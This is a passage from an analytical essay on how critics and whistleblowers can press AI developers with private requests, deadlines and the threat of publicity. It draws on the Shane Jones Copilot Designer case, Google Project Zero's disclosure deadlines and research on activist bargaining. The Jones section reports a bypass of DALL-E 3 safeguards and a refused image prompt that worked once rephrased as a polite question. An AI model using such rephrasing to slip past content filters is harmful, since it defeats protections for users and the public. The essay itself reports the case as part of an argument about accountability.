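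Finally, someone may leak the matter. A critic who wasn't the source should tell the developer so at once. A leak doesn't automatically release the critic from confidentiality terms, but it may bring in people with more power. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 that he had recently obtained a copy of a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and was concerned that the company's agreements might be stifling disclosures to government. Once others are pursuing the issue, a critic may achieve more by supplying accurate details than by starting a separate public campaign.

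### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

A critic can set the triggers in advance or judge each reply as it comes. The main reason to set them in advance is that delays tend to be short and individually reasonable. For example, the critic might allow another week because the policy lead is on holiday, then more time for the lawyers to read the draft. Each extension seems reasonable, but after several of them the model may have been in use for three months.

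A critic may want to believe that a company's delay is innocent, particularly if they like the person they are dealing with. An employee who dreads the next step has even more reason to find the latest reply encouraging. Fixed triggers make it harder to act on such hopes. They also spare a group of signatories from negotiating with each other while negotiating with the company.

However, a critic who sets a rule in advance can't foresee everything they will learn later. The developer may be dealing with a security breach, or a government agency may have asked it to hold the report back. A critic who publishes anyway because the deadline has arrived could do harm and lose the argument. A developer may also be able to avoid escalation with a minimal response. If the senators had planned to escalate unless OpenAI replied by 13 August, its letter of 31 July would have satisfied their rule.

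The critic can avoid the last problem by writing the trigger so that a reply counts only if it deals with what they asked. To leave room for new facts, they can postpone or cancel a step, but only for a reason they can write down and didn't know when they made the rule. An impression that the developer is sincere wouldn't qualify. Someone who isn't talking to the developer should have to approve any decision to postpone a step, cancel it or take it early.

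For the missing test report, the rule might read:

> We are asking the company to publish the September test report, with the biological and cyber results that section 4 lists. The company has until 6 October to agree to publish it by 20 October or to refuse with reasons. If it does neither, we send the formal letter on 7 October. An acknowledgement, an undated promise or an answer about something else does not count. If it refuses with reasons, Priya, who is not in contact with the company, has ten days to check them. We then drop the request, correct it or send the letter. If it agrees but the full report is not online on 20 October, we send the letter on 21 October. If the report is still missing or incomplete after 17 November, we publish the letter. We may move early if the company announces another major release, makes a false public statement about the report or punishes anyone for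 raising this. We may postpone or cancel a step because of a new fact. Either needs a written reason and Priya's agreement. We postpone only once, to a fixed date.

The critics should keep this rule private, because a full list of exceptions would show the developer how to get a delay. Neither Casar's follow-up letter nor Jones's letters show that their writers had such a rule, so the case for one rests mostly on reasoning.

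### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested AI image generators on his own time, including Copilot Designer, a Microsoft product that runs on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Between December 2023 and March 2024 he went from reporting internally to contacting a federal regulator, and he explained most of the steps in his letters.

On 1 December the Microsoft engineer told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They told him to file a report in Microsoft's security system as well. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*, he was told the same day that the problem didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, that he should try OpenAI's website, and that the case was closed. That referral prompted him to submit the details through OpenAI's site on 9 December.

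OpenAI had not replied to him after five days, and on the morning of 14 December he found that the flaw still worked. Both prompted him to publish a letter on LinkedIn that day urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately. He had not first written to the board privately, and he was now asking for much more than a repair.

Reports give different dates for this post. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*, which summarises CNBC's reporting, places it in January, while O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, places it in December. The copy that Jones attached to his later letters gives 14 December, as does GeekWire, so December is much better supported. A January date would make Jones look more patient, because he would have given OpenAI weeks to answer.

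Jones told his managers about the post. His manager then said that Microsoft's legal department demanded its deletion and would email the reasons. Jones deleted the post but, by his account, never received the reasons, though he asked repeatedly over the following month. On 30 January he wrote to two US senators, a member of the House and the attorney general of Washington state. The legal department's silence and new evidence of harm triggered this step. A week earlier, the news site 404 Media had linked fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift to a group that used Microsoft's tool among others. GeekWire described the origin of the images as unclear, so the images supported his general warning better than any claim about the particular flaw he had reported.

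Microsoft gave GeekWire a different account. It said that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended that he use internal channels before going public, and that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI also said it had investigated immediately and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Jones responded by quoting the message that closed his internal report on 1 December, and said Microsoft still hadn't contacted him to discuss his concerns.

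Together, the two companies' statements amounted to a reasoned refusal, made through a news site two months after Jones's first report. They gave too little detail for an outsider to judge who was right about the flaw. If either company had sent Jones its findings in early December, he could have checked them before he posted.

His later complaints depended less on the disputed flaw. On 14 February he called for Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily, in an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. He escalated because, in his words, "I don't see action being taken". He reported that the prompt "car accident" alone had produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear. A user could get such a picture without bypassing anything, so the companies' earlier answer no longer addressed his complaint. CNBC later repeated his tests successfully, according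 to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024).

When Microsoft wouldn't withdraw the product, Jones suggested smaller steps, adding disclosures and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By his account the company did neither. That triggered his letters of 6 March to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to the board committee. In the second letter he asked for three independent inquiries, the first into whether Microsoft's lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the LinkedIn post. He was now putting the company's handling of his complaint ahead of the images. O'Brien reported that Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and again pointed to its internal channels.

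Jones wrote privately to Microsoft's board after he had posted publicly and approached elected officials. He could have written to the board in January, when the legal department failed to explain itself. The board might have ignored him, but it would have had a chance to act before the dispute reached the press.

Microsoft changed the product within two days of the March letters. It blocked prompts including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also refused to show children playing assassins with assault rifles, one of the examples in Jones's internal post. It could still produce images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* found that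 the tool refused the prompt "automobile accident" but produced pictures when the writer rephrased it as a polite question.

Microsoft described the changes as part of its continuous monitoring and did not credit Jones. The timing suggests that the March publicity mattered. But CNBC published its story on the day he sent the letters, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the press from that of the FTC or the board. Neither The Decoder nor Windows Central mentions a new age rating or the disclosures he requested.

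## How long to wait for a response

The critic in the example gave the developer two weeks to reply and four weeks to publish the missing test report. A longer wait gives the developer more chance to settle the matter privately, but the problem continues in the meantime. The critic should therefore wait another day for as long as

> p × V > h

Here p is the chance that a satisfactory private answer arrives that day, given that none has arrived yet. V is how much better a private answer would be than a public fight, and h is the harm from one more day of delay. V is small if the critic would probably win a public fight and lose little by it.

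Suppose, using invented numbers, that a private answer is worth 100 units more than a public fight and each day of delay does 1 unit of harm. The critic should then keep waiting only while the daily chance of an answer is above 1 per cent, the point at which the expected gain equals the harm. At 2 per cent, another day brings an expected gain of 2 units, but at 0.5 per cent it brings only half a unit.

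Nobody can measure these units, but the critic only needs the ratio of V to h, which is the number of days of continued harm they would accept in return for settling privately. If that number is 100, the break-even chance of a good answer is one in a hundred per day, or about 26 per cent over 30 days. With these numbers, the critic can ask whether there is better than a one-in-four chance of a good answer in the next month.

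The rule is based only on the next day, which works if the chance of an answer falls over time. It usually does, because developers tend to agree early to requests they find easy, and each silent week makes agreement look less likely. Suppose the chance starts at 4 per cent a day and halves every two weeks. It reaches 1 per cent on day 28, and by then the critic has had a little under an even chance of a good answer. Waiting another 28 days would bring a 14 per cent chance of one, worth 14 units, but would cause roughly 25 units of harm.

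Sometimes the chance rises instead. If a board will discuss the request on day 40 and nobody can decide before then, the daily chance is close to zero until the meeting. A critic who looked only one day ahead would give up immediately, so they should consider the whole wait. Waiting 40 days loses 40 units, but an even chance that the board agrees is worth 50, so waiting makes sense. Software companies' answers also arrive in batches. Google Project Zero's public log of flaws reported in 2026 lists eight in Apple's image-handling code that Apple fixed on the same day, 26 October, after 46 to 62 days. It helps to ask a developer when the people who decide will next meet.

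The wait between the private note and the formal letter should be much shorter, since a letter keeps the matter private and loses the critic only some goodwill. If avoiding the letter is worth 10 units instead of 100, the critic should wait only while the daily chance of an answer is above 10 per cent. The chance may be that high in the first week or two after writing to a friendly contact, but it seldom is later.

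### When a release is coming

A critic may need to publish sooner if the developer has set a release date, because public criticism may do much less once the model is out. Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer will release a model on day 20 and a public post needs ten days to have its full effect. From day 10, each day of waiting reduces what the post can achieve by 5 units, so the daily harm rises from 1 unit to 6. The chance of a private answer on day 10 is about 2.4 per cent, which is worth only 2.4 units. The critic should therefore publish on day 10, instead of waiting until day 28 as they would have without the release.

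Developers also change their dates. In November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company postponed pre-training of its next models, usually the first stage of building them, from November to January, and might delay further if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. A critic whose deadline depended on the November start would have gained at least six weeks. A safer deadline is a set number of days before the event, with a fixed last date in case the event is repeatedly postponed.

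### Google Project Zero's deadlines

Google's Project Zero team has one of the best-documented records of using deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019), last updated on 29 July 2025, sets out its policy. Until November 2026, the team gave a company 90 days to fix a flaw after reporting it privately. If the company met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. In the policy's example, a company releases a fix on day 47 and the team publishes on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, the team normally published anyway.

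A company could get up to 14 more days, but only if it committed to releasing a fix in that time. Project Zero introduced this grace period in February 2015 after some awkward cases, including one in which a company's monthly update was due two days after the deadline. The deadline was 7 days for a flaw that attackers were already using. If a company refused to fix a flaw, Project Zero published the details with its own assessment of the company's response. Google rarely made other exceptions. It extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines, including one to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws.

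Project Zero counted 1,927 issues between the start of grace periods and 29 July 2025. Companies fixed about 97 per cent of them in time, 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix.

Companies missed the 90-day date in 298 cases, but in four out of five of these they had a fix ready within the two-week grace period. The team's totals imply that it published 35 of the 204 earlier issues unfixed, or 17 per cent. If it had kept to a strict 90 days after 2015, the share would have been about 15 per cent, assuming that companies worked at the same speed. A short extension tied to a firm date may therefore have prevented most of the public disclosures that would otherwise have happened.

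The figures are weaker evidence for the 90-day deadline itself. Project Zero compiled them, chose which products to examine and judged what counted as fixed. Without a control group, nobody knows how many of the 1,629 fixes would have arrived within 90 days anyway. For comparison, before the team existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws without deadlines, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Project Zero also reports that one company responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but those companies may have had other reasons to improve.

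Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it, giving the company, product, report date and deadline but no technical details. Tim Willis of Project Zero said the notices were mainly for manufacturers who build other companies' components into their products and have to pass on the fixes. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on companies but thought a notice that didn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. But on 3 November 2026, five of the six unfixed reports past their deadline in the log concerned Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. Google had left three of the Pixel flaws unfixed for more than seven months, so even a deadline set by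 a company's own staff doesn't always produce a fix.

It would usually be a mistake for a critic of an AI developer to copy the early notice by announcing that they have written to the board and expect an answer by 17 November. Willis could argue that software flaws neither surprise nor alarm anyone, but an unexplained safety complaint to the board would itself be news. Journalists would ask what was in the letter, and the developer would have much less reason to settle quietly.

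### Why software deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero replaced the policy on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not there is a fix, and will shorten the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It has also dropped the grace period and the extra month for installing fixes.

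One of the team's reasons, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), is that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. In the stopping rule, this raises the daily harm of delay. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If that many honest people had found it, some dishonest ones might have too.

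One of Project Zero's other reasons is its workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has less time to argue with each company about whether a fix is complete or an extension is justified.

At their present speed, many companies would miss the new deadlines. Of the 57 reports with fix times in the 2026 log, companies dealt with 54 within 90 days, but only 36 within 60 days and 19 within 30. The true proportions may be lower, because these figures leave out reports that were still open. Companies told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws, or lead some companies to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also warned that software maintainers would burn out, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

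Some AI developers set such deadlines themselves when they find flaws in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic's disclosure deadline will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. If nobody responds within 15 days, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, though the company reserves the right to publish. If Anthropic ignores a critic's letter for more than 15 days, the critic can reasonably mention Anthropic's own 15-day limit.

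The case for a 30-day deadline is harder to apply here. Attackers can't exploit the discovery that a test report is missing, so waiting doesn't become more harmful for that reason. A critic with one request also has time to consider whether an extension is justified, so they can offer the grace period that Project Zero has dropped.

### Does going public speed up a fix?

The Project Zero figures don't show how publication affects a company that hasn't acted. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied this using records of software flaws from CERT, a coordination centre, and SecurityFocus, a vulnerability database. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened yet. This chance is the same kind of quantity as p in the stopping rule, except that the event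 here is the release of a fix and the flaw may already be public.

Disclosure raised a company's chance of releasing a fix on a given day nearly two and a half times, for example from 1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that instant disclosure brought a fix forward by almost 29 days. They also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't handled, perhaps because CERT communicated better with them. For the 2010 paper, they checked their findings against another public data set and got consistent results.

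Flaws were not chosen at random for public or private disclosure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Derek Jones ran into this problem when he re-analysed data the researchers had made available, in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on his blog The Shape of Code. His first graph shows companies taking longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws. He suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies fix those first. He then used a hazard model to allow for severity and other differences, and concluded that fixes took 35 per cent longer when disclosure was private. A later version of the model put the figure at 63 per cent.

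Derek Jones may have misread the direction of his results. In the kind of model he used, a positive coefficient normally means that the event happens sooner, and his average coefficient for private disclosure is positive. That would mean companies fixed privately reported flaws faster, as in his graph. His coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, which supports this reading because Arora and colleagues found faster fixes for both. But the effect isn't stable, since the same model implies slower fixes for privately reported flaws of average severity in 2003, the last year of his data. The model also explained little of the variation in fix times, as he acknowledges. His re-analysis is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate, including the one from Arora and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that private reporting works better.

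The security firm Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied a later stage, when customers install a company's fix. They analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. When someone published working attack code before a fix was available, attackers got an average head start of 47 days, and security teams took longer to deal with the flaw even after the fix arrived. The article presents this as evidence that early publication doesn't create urgency. But the delay was among customers, whereas Arora and colleagues studied the companies that write the fixes, so both findings could be true.

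Kenna and Cyentia also caution that published attack code may simply make attacks easier to detect. Kenna's technology chief, Bellis, says in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that attack code rarely comes before a fix. The study is most relevant to a critic of an AI developer when the complaint includes a method for misusing a model.

Arora and colleagues compared flaws that were already public with flaws that weren't, as did Derek Jones. Neither measured whether threatening to publish on a given date makes a private answer more likely, which is what a critic who is still waiting needs to know. To test this, researchers would have to give deadlines to some companies at random and compare them with the rest. Project Zero's record covers threatened disclosure, since companies fixed most of the flaws before the team published anything, but the team set deadlines in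 nearly every case, so there are few cases without deadlines to compare.

Project Zero understands that some companies handle its reports before those from people who set no deadline. The companies it consulted in 2026 also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones. So a deadline can probably get a request handled sooner, at least when the company believes it, but it may delay other people's requests. At an AI developer, for example, the person who has to finish a late test report may also be responsible for testing the next model.

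If publication itself gets results, a private answer is worth less by comparison, and the critic should wait less time. If the threat of publication gets most of the results, the critic should announce the publication date early and give the developer time to respond.

### How far this applies to AI developers

A software company needs time to write, test and release a fix for a reported flaw, and both sides usually want that fix. A dispute over safety policy may have no such fix. For example, a critic may want the policy to cover updates as well as new models, while the developer may think the present wording is right. Waiting another month won't change the developer's mind if nobody there is considering the question.

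A request that is harder to grant doesn't always deserve a longer wait, because it may have so little chance of success that the critic should stop waiting sooner. A critic who requests a policy change can use the first two weeks to find out who will decide and on what date. If the developer can answer both questions, a longer wait is reasonable.

The missing report is closer to a software flaw, because both sides can tell when the developer has published it. How long publication should take depends on why the report is missing. A finished report may need only a final check, but if the developer never ran the biological tests, the report could take months. The critic should ask for the reason before accepting or rejecting a later date.

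Publication also gives an AI developer less reason to act within days than it gives a software company. A software company whose flaw becomes public has to worry that someone will attack its customers that week, while an AI developer accused of failing to publish a report faces embarrassment and perhaps questions from regulators. The increase that Arora and colleagues measured may therefore be larger than the one to expect in disputes of this kind.

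### Suggested waiting times

The waiting times in this table are judgements, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. They run from the day the critic sends the first note.

| Request | First answer | Change or decision | Public post if the developer doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a factual error | 2 working days | 1 week | After 1 week, without a formal letter |
| Publish a missing document | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | After 8 weeks, following a formal letter |
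| Change a policy | 2 weeks, to say who will decide and when | 60 days | After 90 days, following a formal letter |
| Act before an imminent release | 1 or 2 working days | Before the release | As soon as the answer is overdue, if possible at least 10 days before the release |

A developer needs little time to make a factual correction because it can check the claim and edit a page. The shorter limit of a day or two still applies to a false statement made to journalists.

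Two weeks for a first answer is in line with some software policies, such as Anthropic's 15 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the security firm modzero publishes a flaw immediately if a company ignores several messages during the first 14 days. After two weeks without an answer, a critic of an AI developer should usually send the formal letter instead of publishing. In the test report example, the eight weeks run from 22 September to 17 November.

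The 90-day wait for a policy change has no special authority, and Project Zero is abandoning that figure for software. Ninety days allows time for a formal letter and perhaps a board meeting, but the critic should stop waiting sooner if nobody will say who is deciding. For an imminent release, the critic should write to someone senior at once, and a 24-hour deadline is reasonable if the release is only days away. Employees in the EU who report under the EU Whistleblower Directive must follow its statutory time limits instead.

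The critic can allow one extension of up to two weeks if the developer commits to a date and explains what work remains. CERT/CC's *When you say it's gonna happen now* accepts good-faith progress and important information that emerges late as reasons to delay publication, and suggests that a neutral third party can sometimes help. If the developer writes on 19 October that it needs until 30 October to check the biological results, the critic should normally agree.

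## How the prospect of publicity strengthens a private request

A deadline puts pressure on a developer only if the developer expects something unwelcome to follow, usually a public post. How much the prospect of a post strengthens the request depends on how much the developer would have to give up to meet it, how much the post would hurt the developer, and whether agreeing would prevent the post.

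### The developer's choice

Call the cost of doing what the critic asks c, and the developer's loss from public criticism L. The developer also has to guess two chances: p, that the critic will go public if it refuses, and q, that the critic will go public even if it agrees. (In the rule for how long to wait, p meant something else, the daily chance of a good answer.) Refusing costs the developer pL on average, and agreeing costs c + qL. The developer does better by agreeing when

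> c < (p − q)L

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c is 4 and L is 10.

| Chance of criticism after a refusal (p) | Chance of criticism after agreement (q) | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of agreeing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Agrees |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | Refuses |

Suppose public criticism would do a developer 10 units of harm, and making the requested change would do 4. If the developer expects a 30 per cent chance of criticism after refusing, it refuses, because the expected harm of 3 is less than 4. At 50 per cent, the expected harm of refusing rises to 5, so it agrees. But if it also expects a 20 per cent chance that the critic will attack it after it agrees, it refuses again, because agreeing no longer fully protects it from criticism and the expected harm of agreeing rises to 6.

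A critic can also strengthen a private request by lowering q, the chance of publication even if the developer agrees, though this is easy to overlook when focusing on the threat. When q is 0.2, the critic would have to raise p, the chance of publication if the developer refuses, above 0.6 to win agreement. Lowering q may be much easier, for instance by stating in the letter exactly what will stay unpublished if the developer agrees.

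Some requests are too costly for a threat of publicity to win. If L is 10, the developer will refuse anything that costs it more than 10, even if the critic is certain to publish after a refusal and to keep quiet otherwise. Publishing a test report probably costs less than the bad publicity would. Cancelling a flagship model almost certainly costs more, so a critic who wants that has to convince the developer that cancelling is right, or find someone with more power, such as a regulator. Mentioning publicity adds nothing if the developer sees at once that it has made a mistake and wants to fix it.

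### Why the developer needs an assurance

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter on war and coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works together with an assurance, which may be implicit. To the person threatened, the pain has to "appear contingent on his behavior". Schelling added that this person has to know what the other side wants, and may need to hear what it doesn't want. A developer that suspects the request for a test report is the start of a campaign to withdraw the model will expect to lose far more than 4 by agreeing. If the critic isn't asking for a withdrawal, they can say so in one line of the letter.

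*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) sets out a fuller theory of how activists bargain with companies. The activist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer: a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise or a promise not to target the company again. The company gives in if conceding costs it no more than the reward and the harm combined. The activist therefore gains by raising the demand until the company is barely willing to concede, which leaves the company as badly off as if it had refused and taken the harm.

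A critic of an AI developer would be unwise to ask for nearly as much as the developer would accept, because they can only guess at the developer's costs. With p at 0.5, q at zero and a loss from publicity of 10, the developer in the example would accept a request costing up to 5. If the loss is actually 9, that limit falls to 4.5, and the developer will refuse a request costing 4.8.

Baron and Diermeier also point out that a company might head off a campaign by improving before anyone asks, but won't if it expects the activist to accept the improvement and then demand more. In their worked example, the demand rises by exactly the amount the company has already conceded. An activist with a reputation for leaving such companies alone gets improvements without having to pay for a campaign, although one group's promise doesn't bind any other group.

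AI developers face many critics at once, so q is never quite zero. If the company in the example publishes its missing report, somebody else may find something in it to attack. The critic can't prevent that and shouldn't promise to, but can promise that they and their co-signatories will not publish the letter or come back with a larger demand on the same point. The developer will find that promise easier to believe if the critic has credited partial progress in the past.

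A critic should not promise silence when a developer has hidden a dangerous failure from its users and offers to fix it only if nobody else finds out. The users may still need to know what happened to them, so the critic should instead offer to describe the failure accurately and to give the developer notice before publishing. Silence does no harm in other cases, such as a missing test report that the developer has since made public.

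### When the developer believes the threat

If a company refuses a private request despite a critic's threat to publish, the threat has failed, and the critic would still face the drawbacks of carrying it out. The critic then has to decide whether publishing would do enough good to justify them. It may, if the post would warn users, interest a regulator or lead people inside the company to reopen the question. Managers may doubt an employee's threat because they know an employee has more to lose by publishing than an outside researcher does.

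A critic who sincerely threatens to publish may still back down. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations sometimes bluff, but that they have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the time came. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he discusses how people can bind themselves to threats they would otherwise prefer to drop. He suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the other side can see the first few carried out. An escalation ladder does this. If the critic has said that a formal letter will follow on 7 October, and it arrives that morning, the developer has more reason to believe that the critic will also publish on the date given.

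A published policy also binds the critic, because anyone can see when the critic breaks it. For example, a company that misses a Google Project Zero deadline knows that making an unexplained exception would embarrass the team. A small group could post a page saying that it writes to developers privately, waits a stated time and then publishes. It should only do this if it is prepared to follow the policy even with developers it likes.

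Co-signatories bind each other, since anyone who wants to back out has to explain it to the rest. But a bigger group can also weaken the assurance. Suppose each signatory has a 5 per cent chance of going public even after the developer agrees. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10 per cent with two signatories and about 23 per cent with five. If p is 0.6 in both cases, the developer in the example will agree to a request from the pair and refuse the same request from the five. The larger group does better only if it is much more likely to publish after a refusal, or if its post would do more damage.

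The critic's record of following through also matters, because carrying out a threat can be expensive. *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (Gantchev, 2010) estimates what activist investors spend at each stage of a campaign. They begin by negotiating over their demands, then seek seats on the board, and may end with a proxy fight, in which shareholders vote on rival candidates for the board. A campaign that ended in a proxy fight cost $10.71 million on average. Costs reduced the activists' returns by more than two-thirds and left a mean net return close to zero. A company might reasonably expect investors to back down when they stand to earn so little by continuing.

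Companies often settle anyway, and Johnson and Swem (2017), in *Reputation and Investor Activism*, think reputation explains much of this. They fitted a model to 2,434 hedge fund campaigns between 1999 and 2016. In the model, a company doesn't know whether an activist is aggressive or cautious, so it judges from the activist's past campaigns. Activists with a strong reputation for fighting started a proxy fight after 26 per cent of refusals, compared with 14 per cent for those with a weak one. Companies settled 44 per cent of the time with the high-reputation group and 29 per cent with the low-reputation group. Johnson and Swem estimate that 19 per cent of the fights would not have been worth their cost without the benefit to the activist's reputation.

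These figures are estimated from data but depend heavily on the model. No database recorded which campaigns ended in settlement, so Johnson and Swem inferred settlements from events such as a change of chief executive or a larger payout to shareholders, some of which might have happened anyway. If the estimates are roughly right, a threat doesn't have to be near certain to have an effect, since even the activists with the strongest reputations did not fight after about three in four refusals.

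A successful bluff doesn't hurt the critic, because nobody finds out that it was a bluff. But if the developer refuses and the critic doesn't publish, the critic has less leverage in later disputes. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that a critic is equally likely to be determined, and publish after 90 per cent of refusals, or timid, and publish after 10 per cent, so p is 0.5. After one refusal that the critic doesn't publicise, the developer should think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the critic is determined, and p falls to 0.18. The most it will now give up to avoid this critic's next post is 1.8, down from 5. If the critic had published, p would have risen to 0.82. A critic who isn't sure that they would publish can avoid this risk by writing "I may write about this publicly", as in the private note about the test report, and giving a firm date only once they have decided.

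Baron and Diermeier thought that activists had an advantage in building a reputation, since a campaign group takes on many companies and most companies face a campaign only occasionally. In AI the reverse is often true, because a handful of developers deal with a stream of critics, many of whom will challenge a developer only once. A critic without a track record may do better to work with an organisation that has one.

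Such an organisation also needs the means to sustain a campaign. Baron and Diermeier describe the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), which expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and so planned no more than three at a time. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it was clear early on that the campaign was unlikely to achieve much. In a separate campaign over timber from old forests, RAN won a commitment from the home improvement chain Home Depot and then turned to Lowe's, a competitor. Lowe's agreed before RAN had run any advertisements against it.

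New groups seem to build their records partly through publicity that has little other effect. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) studied about 2,500 campaigns by nongovernmental organisations against US companies. In their first campaigns, the groups tended to act on the day of a company's annual meeting, when media attention peaks but shareholders have already cast most of their votes. These campaigns brought coverage and donations but had little effect on that year's votes or on the company's environmental and social performance. More experienced groups campaigned in the months before the meeting. Their campaigns raised support for shareholder proposals, and the companies' environmental and social scores improved afterwards.

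Fioretti and colleagues found no systematic change in the kinds of company that groups targeted as they ran more campaigns, which makes it less likely that the experienced groups simply picked easier targets. They also got similar results from an annual index of fashion companies whose publication date is unrelated to the companies' meeting dates. All of these campaigns were public, so the study provides no direct evidence about private letters, but it suggests that a new group's first letter to an AI developer will carry less weight than the same letter from an established group.

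### Does a threat improve private talks?

In theory, the prospect of publicity can strengthen a private request. *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models private talks between an investor and a company's board. The investor knows how much a proposed change would help the company, but the board doesn't. The board also has its own reasons to resist change, such as wanting a quiet life. Because the investor can't prove its claims and has reason to exaggerate, the board learns from a demand only that the investor wants the change.

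Without a threat, private talks work only if the average benefit of the changes the investor would ask for exceeds what the board gives up. If the board values its quiet life at 4 and expects a change to be worth 3, it will ignore the investor. If refusing also carries an expected loss of 2 from a public campaign, agreeing is worth 5 to the board, which is more than the 4 it gives up, so it agrees and the investor has no need to campaign. In Levit's model, a campaign never happens when talks are effective, so a public fight is a sign that private talks failed. Levit also shows that a message everyone can read has no influence on the board in this setting, so a critic who could publish a note still has a reason to send it privately.

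The result depends on Levit's assumption that a successful campaign hurts directors more than they gain from the improvement it forces on them. If it hurt them less, they might prefer to refuse and find out whether the investor cares enough to fight. Levit's *Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, from the same year, shows that the power to overrule someone makes private advice less effective. This can leave the person with that power worse off, especially when overruling is easy. A developer that isn't bothered by bad publicity might likewise treat a critic's threat as a harmless way to test how much the critic cares.

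The evidence from data is less direct. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş (2015) summarises his study with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of private requests by a large investor strongly committed to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009 the investor pursued 2,152 series of contacts with 613 US companies, and the company made the requested change in 18 per cent of them. The rate was 24 per cent for requests about corporate governance and 13 per cent for environmental and social ones, which are closer to what critics ask of AI developers.

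Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and had the capacity to change, particularly for environmental and social requests. The bargaining model predicts this, since these companies have a high L and a low c. Working with other investors or interested groups also helped, as did an earlier success with the same company. But Karakaş describes this style of engagement as less confrontational than that of hedge funds, and he doesn't compare requests made with and without a threat of publicity, so the study can't show how much a threat would have added. This investor, like TIAA-CREF, also held shares in the companies, so an outsider writing to an AI developer would probably succeed less often.

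The successes that Karakaş describes took a median of one year from first contact. A critic who went public after 90 days would have interrupted at least half of them. Many of those requests were probably harder to meet than a request to reword a safety policy. Still, a critic should allow at least 90 days for a policy change when the developer has named the people working on it and they are making progress.

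Activist investors now get much of what they want through settlements. They won 86 board seats in the first half of 2025, most of them without a proxy fight, according to *Occasional Activists and the Evolving Landscape of Shareholder Activism in 2025* (2025). Both sides wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a public contest. The threat of a fight may have encouraged companies to settle, but the pattern would look the same if companies were giving in to better arguments.

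*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* comes closer to isolating the effect of a threat, using an online experiment in which a company could work with a cooperative activist to avoid being targeted by a confrontational one. Participants playing the company offered the cooperative activist more when the confrontational one could do more harm. If AI developers behave the same way, a researcher who only sends polite private notes may benefit from the existence of a more confrontational campaign group. The size of the effect may not carry over to real companies, because participants in an experiment have no colleagues to face or lawyers to consult.

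### How threats fail

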